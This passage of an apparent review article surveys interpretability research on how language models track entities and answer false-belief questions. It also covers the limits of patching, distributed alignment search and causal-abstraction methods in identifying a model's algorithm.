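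High accuracy doesn't show which algorithm a stronger model uses, because good retrieval may be enough to follow a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked where objects ended up in short, readable narratives. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. The accuracy of human readers, who had limited time, fell from 87 to 65 percent as more objects and movements were added. Drożdż and Heilbron note that nobody has yet shown that models use scans to understand language.

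Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, is the largest model whose internals any of these studies examined on changing facts. It made fewer of the predicted mistakes than CodeLlama-13B in all three situations. This could be because larger models retrieve more carefully or because they begin to track changes as they read, but error rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

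## False-belief stories: a mechanism for minds or for any mismatch with reality

Nothing in the lookback is specific to beliefs, so the CausalToM experiments don't show whether language models have a mechanism specifically for reasoning about minds. Psychologists have asked the same question about people and designed a control to help answer it.

In a false-belief task, the world changes without a character noticing. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, a brain-imaging paper, gives the example of Julia, who sees an ice cream van drive towards the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall. She will look for it at the lake. To predict this, a reader has to track her outdated belief separately from the facts.

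A story about an outdated photograph requires the same separation but involves no mind. If Julia photographs the van by a pond and the van then moves to the market place, the picture still shows it by the pond. The control stories that *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes also include old maps and signs. In people, the temporo-parietal junction, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex are more active for false beliefs than for false photographs, as *Taking common ground into account* also found. The usual interpretation is that human brains have machinery specialized for reasoning about minds.

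Language models might also have machinery dedicated to minds. They might instead use general procedures that compare a stored version of the facts with the current one and retrieve whichever the question requires, or they might rely on wording that usually goes with one answer. Stories about outdated photographs should engage the general procedures but not machinery dedicated to minds. A model that relies on wording should answer incorrectly when a small change in the story alters what the character can know.

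### Heads that respond to outdated information

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for the responsible attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analyses in Gemma-2-27B-it. They patched one head's output at a time at the last token of the prompt.

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane, so she would look for it on Elm Avenue. In the other, she watches the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she would again look on Elm Avenue. If a head's output in the first story signals that her belief is out of date, patching it into the second should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer for both stories. The lookback experiment that produced "beer" used the same kind of test.

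In Qwen, the heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. Other pairs of stories differed in the right answer but not in whether Alice's view was out of date. For these, the heads that mattered were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both properties changed at once, the sum of a head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect almost perfectly (r = 0.98 in Qwen and 0.99 in Gemma). The models apparently determine which version of the facts the question requires, and later heads fetch the answer.

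Sahin and colleagues then replaced Alice with a photograph in one test and the whole story with a few lines of Python in another. `b = a.copy()` makes an independent copy of the list `a`, so `b` stays the same when `a` later changes, just as a false belief stays the same when reality changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. Across all 1,920 heads in Qwen, the effects for beliefs were similar to those for photographs (r = 0.76) and even more similar to those for code (r = 0.87).

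They also selected 22 heads using the belief stories and shifted these heads' outputs along the average difference between outdated and up-to-date prompts. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of how far a direction from the same task moved it.

| Source of the direction | Belief stories | Photograph stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
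| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs and code work well on questions about beliefs, which is strong evidence that these heads aren't used only for reasoning about minds. Shuffling the directions among the heads removed almost all of the effect. Transfer to the other two tasks is weaker, so each task probably also uses directions of its own, although the choice of heads favours the belief stories.

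It is less clear that the heads detect a mismatch. In the stories, the outdated location always comes before the current one, so a signal that a character's view is out of date is hard to distinguish from one that selects the first location. In the code task, Sahin and colleagues could vary the queried item's position separately, and the heads' outputs depended much more on whether the list was a copy than on position. Patching also still worked when they put the answer in the same position in both prompts. But the original value came before the changed one, so the signal could mark the earlier version, much like an ordering ID.

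Another code experiment is hard to explain with a pure mismatch detector. The heads' outputs differed between copies and aliases even when the queried item hadn't changed, so both lists held the same value for it. A signal about which version to consult would explain this better, though position also affected the outputs.

To test whether the signal guides retrieval, the researchers shifted Qwen's residual stream just before layer 42 along the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories. The later heads then attended more to the other location, but the answers changed less. Adding the difference to true-belief stories reduced accuracy from 93 to 64 percent, while adding a random direction reduced it to 86 percent. Subtracting the difference from false-belief stories reduced accuracy only from 97 to 94 percent. Restoring the later heads' original queries reversed 58 percent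 of the shift in answer scores for true-belief stories and 21 percent for false-belief stories, so the signal affects the answer only partly by redirecting attention.

Sahin and colleagues found no further circuit specific to beliefs, but they acknowledge that one may exist. Their stories also involve only one change and one character's belief about it, so the results don't cover beliefs about other people's beliefs or characters who receive several updates.

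### A shared value slot and separate routers

Steele and Wen studied texts that state both a belief and the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used distributed alignment search to find small subspaces that control the answer in Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

One such subspace is at the colour word. Patching it changes the colour the model reports, whether the question is about Anna's belief or reality. In the three main models, subspaces trained on one kind of question were 87 to 95 percent as effective at controlling answers to the other kind. Steele and Wen call this subspace a value slot because it holds a colour without marking it as believed or real. A linear probe on the same token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could still distinguish believed from real colours, but that information lies outside the subspace that controls the answer.

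The model selects between belief and reality at the last token of the question, in subspaces that Steele and Wen call routers. Suppose the model is about to give the cup's true colour, red, and the researchers patch in the router from a text in which someone believes a bowl is green. In every case, the answer changes to the colour Anna believes the cup to be, blue, rather than to green, so the patch does not carry a colour. A patch from a statement about reality switches the answer from the believed colour to the true one. Patching either router produces little of the other's effect.

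Distributed alignment search can find directions that change an answer when patched but that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and Wen therefore removed the routers from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96 to 0 percent on beliefs and from 100 to 2 percent on reality, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect. A secondary control for the patches failed in Qwen and was uninformative in Mistral, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Steele and Wen attribute the failure to patches that push activations slightly outside their normal range.

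A router that separates belief from reality may not be specific to minds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* tested this by replacing the belief with a painting, the past or a hypothetical situation. Subspaces trained on one kind of context also controlled the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is full control, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The threshold for a shared mechanism was set in advance at 0.7, and some individual runs of the Qwen and Falcon models fell below it. Subspaces trained on paintings, the closest case to a photograph, transferred least. All the beliefs in this study were stated outright, so the results don't show how a model infers a belief from what a character saw.

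The routers and the divergence heads may have different functions. Sahin and colleagues always asked about the character's view and varied whether it was out of date, while Steele and Wen varied whether the question was about the character's view or about reality.

### Belief heads and when they form

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, run on AI agents, that found another set of heads. The system forms hypotheses about how models work, then designs and runs experiments to test them. To study how belief heads form, it used Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have released versions saved throughout training.

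In one of its prompts, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the question is either where James thinks it is or where it is in reality (New Jersey). In Pythia-1B, switching off a single head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86 to 34 percent but had much less effect on questions about reality. Switching off three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 78 to 21 percent, while accuracy on questions about James's belief rose to 100 percent. Neither change made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

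The model could easily answer questions about a person's stated belief early in training, by about 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on questions about reality when the person believed otherwise improved later and more gradually. Between 2,000 and 143,000 steps, switching off each group of heads did more damage as the ability that group supports improved. The system also found such heads in OLMo, but in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B the ability to state the facts depended on about 25 heads rather than three.

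These experiments show that the heads matter for the two questions, but "belief head" may be too specific a name. A model can answer the question about James by copying "Los Angeles" from the previous sentence, while the question about reality requires it to ignore that sentence and recall a fact. So one group of heads could support copying and the other recall, with no representation of James's mind. Every conflicting statement in these prompts is someone's belief, so attributing the false claim to an old map instead would help separate the two explanations.

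### Dedicated units, general machinery or cues

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for units dedicated to theory of mind in 11 language models. They used a contrast from brain imaging, selecting the units that were most active for false-belief stories compared with false-photograph stories. Switching these off lowered scores on theory-of-mind tests no more than switching off random units. Switching off units selected by comparing hard with easy arithmetic lowered the scores more.

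In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result with much larger sets of stories and several other contrasts, including economic games. Across 20 models, switching off the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores slightly more than switching off the least responsive ones. But it also impaired understanding of implied meanings and, in the models they checked, impaired entity tracking about as much, so the units may matter for following a story in general.

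Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with individual parameters in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. In models with rotary position embeddings, altering as little as 0.001 percent of the parameters sharply reduced false-belief scores. The same change made the models worse at repeating their input and, in most cases, at general knowledge questions. We would expect this if the parameters help models find things in a text.

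The evidence that models rely on cues comes mainly from their behaviour. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Tomer Ullman's test with a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone who reads the label will expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Sahin and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy on stories generated to be difficult fell to 9 percent for GPT-4o and 0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, both models from 2024.

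Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages in which one character moves another's belongings. Only 14 models reliably changed their predictions depending on whether the owner was present. The best reached 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 82.7 percent for people.

Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models, but what John had seen affected people more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that an association between "thinks" and false claims can be learned from text, but that working out what a character knows may require a model of the whole situation.

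These results show that some models use cues, but not that cues explain every success. Steele and Wen wrote stories in which two characters paint a cup different colours and Carol sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter Carol sees changed the models' answers about her belief in at least 98.5 percent of cases. A model that just repeats the last colour or reacts to the word "thinks" couldn't do this, because the swap changes neither the last colour nor the word. The Python results also make it unlikely that Qwen has merely memorized false-belief stories, although Sahin and colleagues note that it could have learned a very abstract template.

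The evidence so far favours a general mechanism over a circuit dedicated to beliefs, at least for simple stories that models answer correctly. The strongest evidence is that directions found using photographs and code transfer to beliefs, and that units selected for false beliefs also matter for other tasks. Neither result rules out a belief-specific step elsewhere in the network.

### Where the lookback fits

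The lookback is compatible with this general account, but its role is unsettled. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model uses the stored or the current value, and that a lookback then finds the right token. But because there are only two locations to choose from, they can't distinguish a pointer from a bias towards one location. Steele and Wen place the lookback earlier, as the step that fills the value slot when the model has to infer a belief. They think a router could be close to the source of a lookback's pointer, but they haven't tested whether attention heads match it to an address.

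CausalToM can't settle whether the mechanism is specific to minds or handles any mismatch with reality, because Bob has no belief about Carla's cup rather than an outdated one. A useful test would replace Bob with a camera that either does or doesn't have Carla in view, and ask the model what the recording shows. If the visibility lookback works the same way, it doesn't depend on the observer having a mind.

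## How far the methods can tell one algorithm from another

A single label for each event would explain the results of most CausalToM patches as well as separate ordering IDs do. Similarly, any model that uses an associative scan must show the scan's signatures, but showing them doesn't prove that a model uses one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. An algorithm is identifiable in this sense if no other algorithm would pass the same tests.

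### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the methods' tests. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part that connects inputs to the output.

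Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they found about 536 ways per circuit to interpret every neuron as a logic gate. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

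A single neuron shows how the number of possible interpretations gets so high. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both interpretations fit everything the neuron does, and each allows different interpretations of the neurons in the next layer.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

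XOR is an unusually weak test, though, because it has only four possible inputs and two outputs. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. The word problem on S5 should narrow the choice further, since a hypothesis has to predict which of 120 states a patch will produce. But Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models still has to show why it would.

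One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The reply is reasonable when two explanations agree on every case, but less helpful when they could disagree on untested cases, as separate IDs and event labels might in a story where one person fills two containers. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because in these experiments simplicity didn't favour one explanation over the others.

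### When any network fits any algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that perfectly solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.

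Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The map then runs the algorithm itself, so a perfect score gives no information about the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using a task about names. Given that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, the model should name the recipient, "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Using a nonlinear map, the researchers reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map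 fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, so that each variable has to occupy a subspace of the activations. In the same experiment, a linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end of training. The theorem doesn't undermine the main lookback experiments, because distributed alignment search normally uses linear maps, and a patch that replaces a whole vector involves no fitted map.

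Restricting the maps to linear ones could miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no variable in a pretrained language model is known to require a nonlinear map, but it mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. The D4 transformer that represents one quantity as a product of two others is a similar case. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

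Another safeguard is to test the map on cases that differ from those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* bases its reply on this kind of test. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, but argues that a good explanation must also predict behaviour in new situations.

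The paper gives the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If she uses a general algorithm for comparing relations, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the original test identified something narrower than a general algorithm. Linear maps may be more likely to pass such tests because they stay closer to how the network handles information, but this assumption, though plausible, is unproven.

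### Effects through pathways the model doesn't use

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. Its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so only unit 3 carries the number to the output.

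| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row acts along the diagonal between units 1 and 2. It changes their sum from 1 to 5, the value in the other run, and keeps their difference at 1. The output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored number, but unit 3 still holds a 1. The patch uses the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2, a pathway that is dormant in every normal run.

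Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task about names. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

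| Part patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that place | −8% | 124% |
| Fitted direction | 47% | 141% |
| Fitted direction without the part that later components ignore | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output in a normal run. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, the fitted direction kept most of its effect without the corresponding part. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through, and checking each result with other experiments.

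In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this test also rejects correct explanations. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is clearly the correct answer. But units 2 and 3 can cancel in the output, so part of the direction for unit 3 counts as ignored. Removing that part leaves only a fifth of the effect, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

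Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They argued that researchers should fit a direction to many examples and test it on others. In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair, but in the experiment on names they did test on new names and sentences.

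The objection shows that removing the ignored part isn't a reliable test by itself. But it doesn't explain why changing one direction in the MLP had a clear effect when replacing the whole MLP activation did not. Two subspaces cancelling each other out could normally explain this, but Makelov and colleagues found effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction therefore probably doesn't reflect something the MLP learned.

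*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem that doesn't require a part of the network that later layers ignore. If the inputs form clear enough groups, a linear map can connect a direction that separates the groups to an unrelated direction that steers the output. In Pythia-1B, the researchers found a map that makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one in normal use.

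The problem is harder to spot in their other example because the hypothesis is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry the one. Patching this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary distributed alignment search, which only rotates the activations, had failed to find the variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded.

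Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that this map uses from ordinary runs. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, which suggests that the model hardly needs them, although later components can sometimes compensate for a loss. The geometry also looked wrong, because the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer. The two directions were not perpendicular when the feature was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which does determine the verb form. In that case, ordinary prompts already lay in the regions that produce their usual answers.

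Removing the routers that Steele and Wen found in OLMo-2-7B gave the opposite result, showing that the model needed them. Such a result is much better evidence that a model uses a subspace than a successful patch alone.

An intervention can put a network into an unusual state even without a fitted map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common methods, including distributed alignment search and patching along an average difference, which Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding IDs. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, though such interventions can still change behaviour as predicted. This shift can be harmless, but it can also mean that the intervention shows what the network can do instead of what it normally does.

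### Published circuits as ground truth

Researchers can evaluate a new interpretability method by checking whether it recovers a previously described circuit. Haklay and colleagues tried this with an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and designs its own experiments. The agent had to explain the components of six published circuits, including the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B, and another language model compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but only about as well as a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass.

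The agent was sometimes right when it disagreed with a publication. One paper described a head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The value fetchers in the entity-tracking circuit were a similar case.

Agreement was also hard to interpret. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2's circuit for the names task and their functions, and could guess an algorithm close to the published one for entity tracking. To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into its experimental results for the names task. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so it did use the results. At lower levels of noise, it may have recognised the pattern in the data or remembered the answer.

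Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require published labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their QK-circuits or OV-circuits should barely change the model's output. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads and scored how well each grouping kept similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups in the entity-tracking circuit scored 0.17, compared with −0.24 for random groups. The groups therefore capture some similarity in function, even though their labels don't describe every head correctly.

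### The tests that add most

A hypothesis gains much more support from predicting a mistake that nobody has yet looked for than from explaining the model's successes, because rival hypotheses that explain the successes equally well usually don't predict the mistake. The global remove tag hypothesis predicted that CodeLlama would wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3, and it did.

Predicting an output that neither run gave, such as "beer" in the lookback experiment, is a similarly demanding test, because a patch can't produce that output just by copying the other run's answer.

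Replication across seeds and model families shows whether a finding holds for the task in general or only for one network. Li and colleagues would have missed either the scan or its parity variant if they had trained only one model. By contrast, Prakash and colleagues found the same lookbacks in both Llama and Qwen models.
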